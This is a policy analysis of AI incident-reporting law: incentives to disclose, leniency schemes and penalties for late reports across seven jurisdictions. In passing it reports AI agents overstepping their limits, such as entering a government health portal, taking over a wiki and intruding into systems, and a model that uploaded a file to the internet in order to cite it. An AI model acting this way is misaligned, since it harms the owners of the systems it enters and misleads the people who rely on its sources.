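A similar calculation applies to a company that has already missed its deadline. If it reports now, the authority will certainly know it was late. If it stays silent, it has a 90 percent chance of paying nothing. So, other costs aside, the fine for a late report has to be less than a tenth of the fine for silence for reporting to be cheaper. California's SB 53 sets the same $1 million maximum for both. California courts must consider the severity of the violation, so they could fine a company much less for reporting late, but the company cannot know in advance how much less.

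### What the formula leaves out

Actual fines are usually well below the maximum. Italy's annulled €320,000 fine on OpenAI for its missed notification was less than 2 percent of the maximum. If the European Commission imposed 2 percent of its own €600 million maximum, the fine would be €12 million. At a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected cost of not reporting would then fall from €60 million to €1.2 million. A company's lawyers will base their advice more on past decisions than on the maximum, and there are no past decisions under the AI Act yet.

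Damage to a company's reputation can matter more than a fine. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that listed companies disclosed themselves with attacks that outsiders exposed. Share prices fell by about 0.7 percent in the month the attack came to light when the company disclosed it, and by 3.6 percent when outsiders did. For a company worth $500 billion, the difference would be $14.5 billion. Some of the difference probably reflects the severity of the attacks rather than the failure to disclose them, because the study also found that companies tended to withhold the more severe ones.

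Lawsuits can penalise companies for being candid. California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on about 80 losses of control that the company itself reported. The state would have had much less evidence against a rival that had published nothing. Lawmakers drafting a reporting law can control this effect only by also limiting how other authorities and private plaintiffs can use a report.

The formula also treats the company as one person, but the manager who decides whether to report may be the one whose mistake the report would reveal. The economists Angelucci and Han point out that schemes for companies to report their own crimes reduce the company's punishment and often protect the employees involved. Schemes that let an employee report are rare and have no consistent approach to the company's punishment. An AI engineer who knows about an intrusion that executives want to keep quiet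 would usually need a scheme that accepts reports from employees.

### Penalties that slow reports down

If a reporting deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company can avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents. Jennifer Arlen described the underlying problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). A company that monitors its staff closely deters some wrongdoing, but it also uncovers more of the wrongdoing that remains, and may then be punished for it. If the second effect is larger, a heavier penalty can lead to less monitoring.

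OpenAI, for example, ran an expensive search of its own records. Under a strict reporting duty on the developer, each incident it found could have started a new deadline. A competitor that skipped such a search to save money would have had nothing to report and would have looked safer.

Evidence of what a company could have known may also disappear. After the security incident of 5 July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected server. OpenAI says this had the side effect of clearing a message board that its agents had improvised there. The team had a good reason to rebuild, but a regulator investigating what the company knew would have wanted those messages. The EU requirement to keep track of incidents would make such a loss harder to excuse.

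Heavy penalties also give lawyers more control over the response to an incident. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often direct the technical investigation so that its findings stay confidential in later lawsuits, and sometimes discourage investigators from writing a report at all. Interviews cannot show how many days this adds to reporting, but a company that has avoided writing down what it learned will find it harder to send a government a useful account.

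Very short deadlines lead companies to report before they know much, or to report things that do not matter. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, saw both after the 72-hour rule took effect in May 2018. By September it was taking about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and about a third came from organisations that decided during the call that they did not need to report. It also complained that some reports were incomplete.

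Staged reports are a reasonable way to handle incomplete information. Under the EU's Code, the first report covers seven items, including the dates, the harm and the model involved, and the root cause analysis comes later, according to act legal. OpenAI could have sent Australia most of those seven items in August. Services Australia could then have closed the portal while OpenAI took the time it still needed to explain why the agent ignored its limits.

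### Limited-use protection in Australia

Since late 2024, Australian law has restricted how the government can use information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident. The restrictions apply to information given to the Australian Signals Directorate or to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the official who manages the government's response to major incidents. Agencies can use the information to help the company and protect others, but not to investigate or punish most civil violations by that company. The protection does not cover crimes, and a regulator can still use its own powers to get the same facts.

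Parliament designed these rules for the organisation that suffered the incident, so they may not protect a developer whose model attacked somebody else. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal might also have fallen outside the rules because the company sent it to Services Australia rather than to either of the two bodies.

The joint select committee's final report recommends extending the protection to information that the law *requires* companies to give certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity. Regulators could not use that information to impose penalties, but they could impose penalties based on their own independent investigations, Piper Alderman reports. The government has not committed to this. Its 10 November announcement did not address limited-use protection, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The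 rapid review published the same day recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

How much the legal protection covers depends on what "independently" means. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI emailed it. If a regulator may read such an email and then demand the logs it describes, the protection does little to protect the company. But if the regulator may not use any evidence the email led it to, OpenAI would probably be immune, because the email led to all the later evidence.

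American criminal law has dealt with the same problem. Prosecutors who compel a witness to testify under immunity cannot later use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against that witness. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove their evidence came from a wholly independent source. This rule gives witnesses strong protection, but it makes some later prosecutions almost impossible. Australia's bill would need to settle somewhere between the two readings, perhaps by letting a regulator use evidence derived from a report only in cases of deliberate or repeated misconduct.

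### The EU's position and the American aviation model

The European Commission's position that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing offers much less protection. The Commission can still use the dates in a report to conclude that it was late, and then open proceedings. act legal compares the Commission's position to the GDPR, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a sanction. China goes further in one respect by letting authorities waive punishment for a company that took precautions and reported on time.

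The best-known model comes from aviation in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake about six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, the space agency, began collecting the reports instead.

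NASA removes names and other identifying details from each report before adding it to a public database. A pilot who breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime or an accident, and if the pilot had no violation on record in the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

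| Scheme | What the reporter gets | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, current rules | Agencies cannot use volunteered information to pursue most civil violations | Crimes, and facts that a regulator obtains by itself |
| Australia, committee's proposal | Regulators cannot base penalties on a compulsory report | Whatever an independent investigation finds |
| EU AI Act | A report is not an admission | Any fine, including one for lateness |
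| US aviation | No fine or licence suspension | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and recent offenders |

An AI version of the pilots' reporting scheme would have weaknesses. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often identify the company even if its name were removed from a report. Pilots also report their own mistakes, while an AI company's report goes through managers and lawyers. The separation between the office that receives reports and the one that imposes fines would be easier to copy. In Australia, the AI Safety Institute could collect the reports and the new regulator could handle enforcement.

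The FAA also has a programme for companies, under which an airline can usually avoid a fine if it discloses its own violation before the agency finds out, stops the violation at once and fixes the cause. This is closer to what an AI developer would need, and the requirement to disclose first gives the airline a reason to report quickly.

### The objection that protection excuses misconduct

Legal protection can let a company avoid penalties simply by filing a report. A developer could run hacking tests with poor controls, report each intrusion on time and never pay anything, while the people whose systems its agents entered received only an apology. Kaplow and Shavell's model supports part of this objection. In the earlier example, a company that stayed silent expected to pay €1 million. If the authority charges nothing for a reported incident, the company can avoid that expected payment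 by reporting, so it has less reason to prevent the incident.

Supporters of protection can reply that the government would often never have learned of the incident without the company's report, as OpenAI's Jason Kwon conceded about the Medicare breach. The public loses very little by giving up a fine that nobody would have imposed, and in return an agency can close the security hole and warn others.

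The US Justice Department has offered cartels a similar bargain since 1993. It automatically grants immunity to the first member to confess, provided that the member meets certain conditions and no investigation has begun. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller's study of 20 years of American cartel cases, estimated that the policy reduced the formation of cartels by 59 percent and raised the rate of detection by 62 percent. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so both figures depend on his statistical model. More importantly for AI, each cartel member fears that another will confess first. A developer that alone knows about its agent's intrusion does not face that pressure, except perhaps from its own employees.

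The reply is convincing for accidents that a company reports promptly, but much less so for recklessness. A law could protect companies that promptly report accidents and exclude reckless conduct, as the aviation scheme does. It could also follow Kaplow and Shavell and charge a reduced fine, so that companies still pay for careless testing. Neither approach would help people whose data the agent had taken. They would need a separate right to compensation.

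### Evidence from other industries

A legal duty to report produces more reports. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office received 3,311 breach reports in 2017–18 and 13,840 in 2018–19, when the GDPR's duty applied for most of the year. Australia's privacy regulator reported 964 notifiable breaches in the first full year of its mandatory scheme and a 712 percent increase in notifications over the previous year, when reporting was voluntary.

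These comparisons have no control group, and publicity about the new laws probably accounts for some of the increase. The UK raised its maximum fine at the same time as it introduced the duty, so its figures cannot separate the effects of the two. Australia's figures are better evidence of the duty's effect, because its courts imposed no civil penalty under the Privacy Act until October 2025. They suggest that many organisations will report because the law requires it, even before anyone has been penalised. Neither country's figures show whether companies reported any faster.

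The best evidence that inspection matters comes from pollution regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose if the agency had recently inspected them, taken action against them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. This fits the formula, because such facilities have reason to think that discovery is likely. But researchers cannot see undisclosed violations, so some of these facilities may have been more likely to disclose because they had more violations.

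Leniency may also encourage companies to disclose minor violations rather than serious ones. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations disclosed under the same policy with those the agency found itself. They concluded that the disclosed violations were relatively minor and often concerned paperwork. An AI regulator that measured its success by the number of reports could be misled, since a company might report dozens of harmless anomalies and withhold the one serious intrusion.

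Notification laws can do some good even if nobody measures whether they speed up reporting. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used the fact that American states adopted such laws in different years to estimate their effect, and found that they reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an estimated 6.1 percent on average. Victims who know about a breach can cancel their cards, and companies may improve their security to avoid the embarrassment of disclosing one.

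None of these studies measures how long companies wait before reporting or whether larger fines shorten the wait. To measure this, a researcher would need to know when each company learned of its incident, but companies rarely publish that date and have a reason to misstate it.

### Disclosure delays at AI companies in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough dates for a rough comparison:

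| Incident | Who made it public first | The developer's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face, without knowing whose model it was | Told the victim on the day it made the connection, and the public a day later |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Anthropic | Wrote to the victims three days after identifying the incidents, but about three months after the earliest one |
| Medicare portal | The Australian government | About a month |
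| German wiki | Outside researchers and Reuters | Weeks, according to unnamed employees |
| RubyGems, a store of software packages | Third parties | Unknown |

The wiki case is the strongest evidence that a company chose silence. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

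Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the episode for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not fully answer an allegation about executives. The company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. If the episode was not a security incident, a fine for late reporting would have made no difference. CNA also reports that OpenAI had acknowledged several incidents, including the one at RubyGems, only after third parties made them public.

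On 16 September the company published a voluntary set of rules for itself, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it had waited to collect several cases into one report, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. Under the new rules, any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

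- Cases that need little further work, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation, within 12 business days.
- Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party. These have no fixed timetable.

So the framework sets deadlines for the simpler cases but not for the ones governments care about most. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI said the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on the slow track. The Medicare breach would presumably have gone there too. OpenAI may well need a long investigation before it can publish a full account of such a case, but that is no reason to delay a short private warning to the victim.

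OpenAI released six reports with the framework. The oldest case dated from October 2025, about 11 months earlier, when a model that could not find a source during a test uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it. None of the six disclosed the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had reported to Services Australia six days before the release. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company said it was also working on a way to report safety and security incidents to the US government. It adds that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened.

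These delays don't clearly support the formula. OpenAI's fit it, since the company was quick when Hugging Face had already discovered the intrusion and slow when nobody in Canberra had noticed anything. But Anthropic wrote to its victims on the next working day after it identified the incidents, even though, as far as anyone knows, they had not noticed anything either. Anthropic may have been more committed to disclosure, or it may have seen how much attention OpenAI was getting that week and decided that silence was too risky.

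The dates are even weaker evidence about the effect of fines. The European Commission gained its power to fine model providers on 2 August, between OpenAI's quick disclosure to Hugging Face and its slow one to Australia. The AI Act did not require OpenAI to tell the Australian government anything, so this sequence doesn't show that the power made OpenAI slower. The framework came less than two weeks after the wiki story, which suggests that publicity was its immediate cause, although OpenAI may also have wanted to shape the reporting rules that legislators were drafting.

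The known cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude incidents that companies have kept hidden. New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, when California's limit may still be 15 days. Comparing the two states may reveal little, because the same few companies will report to both, and both define a critical safety incident so narrowly that there may be no reports to compare.

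## Two incidents compared across jurisdictions

Suppose an AI developer with €20 billion in annual turnover has two security incidents. In one, its model enters a government website during an internal test and reads non-public files but no personal data, much as OpenAI's agent did in the Medicare portal. In the other, outside attackers steal the weights of its best model, along with the names, email addresses and passwords of several million users. Nobody gets hurt. The company learns the facts of both on 1 February 2027 and reports them 30 days later, on 3 March. Reporting the website incident this late breaks no clear rule in the EU, California, New York, Australia, the UK, China or South Korea. Reporting the theft this late breaks clear rules in all of them except California and New York.

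The company does business in all seven places, has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, has signed the EU's Code and has its main EU establishment in Ireland. New York's RAISE Act will be in force by February 2027. The tables give the maximum penalty for the late report alone, not for poor security or the hacking. Hacking is a crime in all seven places, but generally only when it is intentional, so the last column covers only crimes connected with reporting.

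### A model enters a government website

In each row, the website belongs to that place's own government.

| Place | Must the developer report? | Deadline | Days late | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Criminal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Uncertain (AI Act) | "Without undue delay"; 5 days under the Code | 25, if covered | €600 million | European Commission | None under the act |
| California | Probably not (SB 53) | 15 days | 15, if covered | $1 million | Attorney General | None under the act |
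| New York | Probably not (RAISE Act) | 72 hours | 27, if covered | $1 million for a first violation | Attorney General | None under the act |
| Australia | No; **proposed** law would require it | **Proposed**: "immediately" | Up to 30 under the proposal | None now; proposed sum undecided | **Proposed** regulator | **Proposed** offence of egregious non-compliance |
| UK | No | None | None | None | Nobody | None |
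| China | Uncertain (cybersecurity rules) | 4 hours | Almost 30, if covered | 50,000 yuan if no harm results | Cyberspace Administration of China | None for lateness |
| South Korea | No | None | None | None for lateness | Nobody | None for lateness |

The EU's €600 million is by far the largest figure, but the Commission could impose it only if the intrusion caused one of the harms the AI Act lists and the exemption for research and testing did not apply. The Commission may soon have to take a position on both points. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

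Australia's future reporting deadline is not yet known. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) suggests that the new duty may mirror laws that already make firms disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. Those laws are narrower than the article implies, since they cover only critical infrastructure and ransom payments. Under a general 72-hour limit, the company would be 27 days late.

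South Korea's law on frontier AI is unlikely to help here. It sets no deadline for reporting an incident, and its safety duties apply only to systems that meet three conditions. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) lists these as at least 10^26 training operations, state-of-the-art technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights. In January 2026 the government believed that no model in the world met them, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

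A real intrusion would usually affect one government, not seven, and the duty to report it may arise in a different jurisdiction. Article 55 of the AI Act does not state that the harm must occur in the EU. California also wrote SB 53 to apply beyond its borders, whereas New York's act requires a connection with the state, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes. If the website were Australian, the company might therefore have to report the intrusion to the EU but not to Australia.

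### Attackers steal model weights and user data

| Place and law | Must the company report? | Deadline | Days late | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Criminal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Probably, as developer | 5 days under the Code | 25 | €600 million | European Commission | None under the act |
| EU, GDPR | Yes, as controller of the data | 72 hours | 27 | €400 million | Irish data protection regulator | None under the GDPR |
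| EU, NIS2 | Uncertain; yes if it counts as a cloud provider | 24 hours | 29 | At least €400 million | Irish cybersecurity authority | None under the directive |
| California, SB 53 | No, unless somebody is hurt | 15 days | None | None | Attorney General | None under the act |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, unless somebody is hurt | 72 hours | None | None | Attorney General | None under the act |
| California and New York, data breach laws | Yes, to affected residents | 30 days | None | None | Attorneys general | None for lateness |
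| Australia, Privacy Act | Yes, as holder of the data | "As soon as practicable" | About 27 | At least A$50 million | Information Commissioner, through the courts | None for lateness |
| Australia, **proposed** AI law | Yes, as developer | "Immediately" | Up to 30 | Undecided | **Proposed** regulator | **Proposed** offence |
| UK, data protection law | Yes, as controller | 72 hours | 27 | About €400 million | Information Commissioner's Office | None for lateness |
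| UK, **proposed** cyber bill | Uncertain; depends on its services | 24 hours | 29 | 2 or 4 percent of turnover | Sector regulator | None for lateness |
| China, cybersecurity law | Yes, as network operator | 4 hours | Almost 30 | 2 million yuan for a large leak | Cyberspace Administration | Up to 3 years in prison for defying an order after a serious leak |
| China, personal data law | Yes, as handler of the data | Immediately | Up to 30 | 5 percent of turnover | Cyberspace Administration | As above |
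| South Korea, Network Act | Yes, as breached company | 24 hours | 29 | 30 million won | Science ministry | Up to 5 years in prison for deceiving investigators |
| South Korea, privacy law | Yes, as controller | 72 hours | 27 | 30 million won | Personal Information Protection Commission | As above |

The Australian figure of 27 days assumes that the company could have reported within about three days, as the court found in the Australian Clinical Labs case. The UK's 2018 cybersecurity regulations might also apply if the company counts as a cloud provider.

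The assumption that the company operates everywhere matters most in China, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models there. The two Chinese rows therefore describe the position of a developer such as DeepSeek better than that of either company. In the EU, the company's place of establishment matters. Without an establishment there, it would have to notify the data protection authority of every member state with affected users.

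Many of these duties apply only because the attackers took user data. If they had taken only the weights, no data protection law would apply, and Australia might have no reporting duty in force. The AI Act, China's cybersecurity law and South Korea's Network Act could still require a report, as could NIS2 if the company counted as a cloud provider.

### Why the law covers the theft more widely

Most reporting laws already apply to the company in the theft, because it is the organisation that was breached. Lawmakers have only begun to write duties for a developer that is the intruder, as in the website intrusion.

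The pattern extends well beyond these seven places. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer of their own. It found that outside the EU, no provider of a general-purpose model had a binding duty in force to report serious AI incidents. The study left out the United States and China, so this finding does not conflict with SB 53. Australia and the UK each had more than 40 provisions on the governance of such models, but only two on reporting serious incidents.

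The researchers explain convincingly that governments often route AI incidents through reporting systems built for something else, such as data protection or financial supervision, and that each system still covers only the events it was designed for. An AI incident that exposes no personal data and interrupts no service, such as the website intrusion, may therefore not have to be reported, however alarming it is.

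Schwab and colleagues also break a reporting duty into an addressee, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence, and argue that nobody can enforce the duty if any of these is missing. Article 55 fails this test because its time limit is "without undue delay" rather than a fixed number of days. The test seems too strict. Australia's Privacy Act also sets no fixed number of days for giving the regulator a statement, yet a court imposed a penalty of A$800,000 for a late one. A vague limit makes a case harder to prove and gives the company more to dispute, but a 30-day delay with no good reason would be difficult to defend under any wording.

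The American gap has a different cause. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover stolen weights only when the theft leads to death or injury. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested an alternative set of criteria on ten incidents and variations of them. Their criteria call for immediate escalation whenever somebody steals model weights or a developer loses control of a model, even if nobody has been harmed yet. The researchers compare this to the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak.

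The comparison with smallpox works well for stolen weights, because the developer can see the theft but not what the thief does next. It works less well for the website intrusion, a minor loss of control that ended with the test. In the researchers' trial, misbehaviour by an autonomous agent produced only an alert, a lower level of response. A law could likewise require a full report within days for stolen weights and a short notice to the website's owner for a minor intrusion.

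### One theft, several deadlines

If the company confirms the theft at 9am on 1 February, its Chinese report is due by 1pm. The South Korean intrusion report is due at 9am the next day, along with the early warning under NIS2 if the directive applies. Data protection reports in Ireland, the UK and South Korea are due on the morning of 4 February, and the Code's five-day deadline is 6 February. If the company's shares trade on an American exchange and it decides at once that the theft is material, it must also tell investors by 5 February. The data breach laws in California and New York give it until 3 March to notify residents.

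Filing one report does not normally satisfy the others, because the Irish data protection regulator wants to know whose data the attackers took and the AI Office wants to know about the model. The company also cannot count on one regulator to pass its report to another. In 2023, OpenAI wrongly assumed that a regulator would do this.

The time limits may also start on different days. Suppose the company confirms on 1 February that the weights were taken, but only confirms on 10 February that user data was taken too. The Code's limit still ends on 6 February, but the GDPR's 72 hours now end on 13 February, so the report of 3 March is 18 days late instead of 27. A regulator could argue, as the Irish regulator did with Twitter, that a competent investigation would have discovered the loss of user data sooner.

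The company could reduce the risk by sending every authority the same short notice on the first day and adding details later. This would take little effort, since most of these laws accept incomplete first reports. But lawyers may resist, because any error in the notice would be on file with all seven regulators.

### Why similar delays have such different maximums

For a report 27 days late, the GDPR allows a fine of up to €400 million, and South Korean privacy law allows about $20,000. The EU's maximum is more than 20,000 times as large, almost entirely because it is a percentage of worldwide turnover, while South Korea's is a fixed sum. The GDPR also has a fixed alternative of €10 million, so the maximum for a start-up with €1 million in turnover would still be far above South Korea's.

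The caps also cover different things. South Korea reserves its large, turnover-based penalties for poor data protection and treats late reporting as a minor administrative offence. The GDPR's cap for late reporting also applies to some security failures, so legislators had to set it high enough for the worst of those. China's 5 percent cap applies to serious violations of its personal data law in general, and it comes to €1 billion for this company only if the regulator counts worldwide turnover. California's $1 million cap resulted from a political compromise.

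The length of the delay hardly affects any of these maximum penalties. In most of the seven jurisdictions, the maximum is the same for a report 300 days late as for one 27 days late, although a regulator or court would probably impose a larger penalty for the longer delay.

Actual fines for late reporting differ much less than the caps do. Booking.com's €475,000 fine in the Netherlands was about 200 times OpenAI's fine of 3.6 million won in South Korea. The two cases are not very alike, but this ratio is probably a better guide than the caps to what the company would pay.

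### Whether the penalties add up

The largest clear maximum fines for the theft are 2 percent of turnover under the GDPR, 2 percent in the UK and 5 percent in China. Adding the AI Act's 3 percent brings the total to 12 percent, or €2.4 billion. No general rule of international law requires one country to deduct another's fine, so the UK and China could lawfully impose theirs on top of the European ones.

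In the EU, NIS2 bars a cybersecurity authority from fining a company for conduct that a data protection authority has already fined under the GDPR. The Irish authorities therefore probably could not collect €400 million twice for the same late report, though they might argue that failing to notify two offices is two separate violations.

The AI Act and the GDPR have no such rule between them, so the EU's general ban on punishing anyone twice for the same offence would apply. In *bpost* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that two authorities could fine a company over the same facts under different laws if the law made this foreseeable, the authorities coordinated, and the total fit the seriousness of the offence. The Commission and the Irish regulator could probably meet these conditions, since one law protects the public from dangerous models and the other protects people's data, but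 a total of €1 billion for reports that were less than a month late would be hard to justify.

If the company had no EU establishment, each national data protection authority could fine it, but only on behalf of residents of its own country, as heise online's *Clearview* explains. Two authorities therefore could not punish the company over the same person's data, but it could still receive more than two dozen separate fines.

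American states can also bring separate cases. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, Illinois' SB 315 sets a 72-hour deadline and takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's act. Dunne (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a coordinated set with shared definitions, so all three states could demand a report if somebody used the stolen weights to injure people. METR describes the penalties as similar, so first violations in all three would cost the company about $3 million in total, less than 0.02 percent of its turnover.

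In New York the company could also argue that the thief, not the company, caused the injuries. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's act expressly allows this argument and California's does not. The argument would do little to help a company accused of reporting late, because the thief did not delay the report.

Adding up the maximum penalties for the website intrusion is almost pointless, because the total is about €600 million if the Commission wins on every disputed point and close to nothing if it loses on one.

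### Collecting from a company based abroad

If a company keeps its money in California, a European regulator cannot simply ask an American court to collect a fine from it. Courts in the United States often enforce foreign judgments for private debts, but not foreign fines, a rule that The Legal 500's *Enforcement of Judgments in Civil and Commercial Matters* (2022) traces to the 1892 Supreme Court case *Huntington v. Attrill*. A model law on foreign judgments, which many states have adopted, also excludes "a fine or other penalty". JD Supra notes that a judge could still enforce a foreign fine out of comity, meaning respect for another country's courts. Kastlová (2024), in *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, a study for the European Data Protection Board, found no case in which an American court had done so.

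European regulators imposed about €100 million in penalties on Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, for collecting people's photographs without permission. By April 2025 it had paid nothing, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025). Greece tried to deliver its decision through the consulate in New York, but nobody came to receive it. France fined the company again for not paying the first fine (Fortune, 2024). A Greek official told Solomon that the authority had not expected to get the money and had wanted to name and shame the company.

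Clearview could ignore them because it had no offices, assets or customers in the EU. The invented developer has all three, and each authority can seize property within its own borders. The experts Solomon consulted said European enforcement had worked against Google, Amazon and Meta, which have establishments in the EU.

The company's future sales matter more than its present assets. If it earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, or €4 billion a year, a €600 million fine is 15 percent of one year's European revenue, and leaving would cost more than paying. If it earns only €50 million a year there, the same fine equals 12 years of European revenue, and leaving could make sense. The AI Act bases the maximum fine on worldwide turnover, but the Commission's power to collect depends largely on the company's business in Europe. A very large fine on a developer with few European customers could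 therefore leave the Commission with neither the money nor the developer's cooperation.

Some laws require foreign companies to name a local representative. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires this of companies that meet criteria that include worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won, and OpenAI and Google qualify, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). The invented company would also qualify easily. A representative gives the authority somewhere to send its letters, which would have made the Greek consulate's work easier, but does not guarantee that the company will pay.

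Getting evidence from abroad can be as hard as collecting money. Kastlová explains that an authority cannot investigate on another state's territory without that state's consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has agreements with the Dutch and Irish data protection authorities, but its help is voluntary and covers only conduct that both countries prohibit. The second restriction could be a problem in the website intrusion case, because no US federal statute requires a developer to report such an intrusion.

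A European user whose data the attackers stole, and who won damages at home, may have a better chance of collecting them in the United States than a European government would have of collecting a fine. IAPP notes that the rule against enforcing foreign fines does not apply to individuals seeking compensation. To win damages, the user would have to prove that the late report harmed them, for instance because they could have changed a password in time.

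Authorities that cannot reach the company have tried to put pressure on its customers and directors. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face penalties for using Clearview, and investigated whether its directors were personally liable. A similar warning could hurt an AI developer that sells to European businesses through an American website. It would have less effect on one that gives its model away, because users who have already downloaded the weights no longer depend on the developer.
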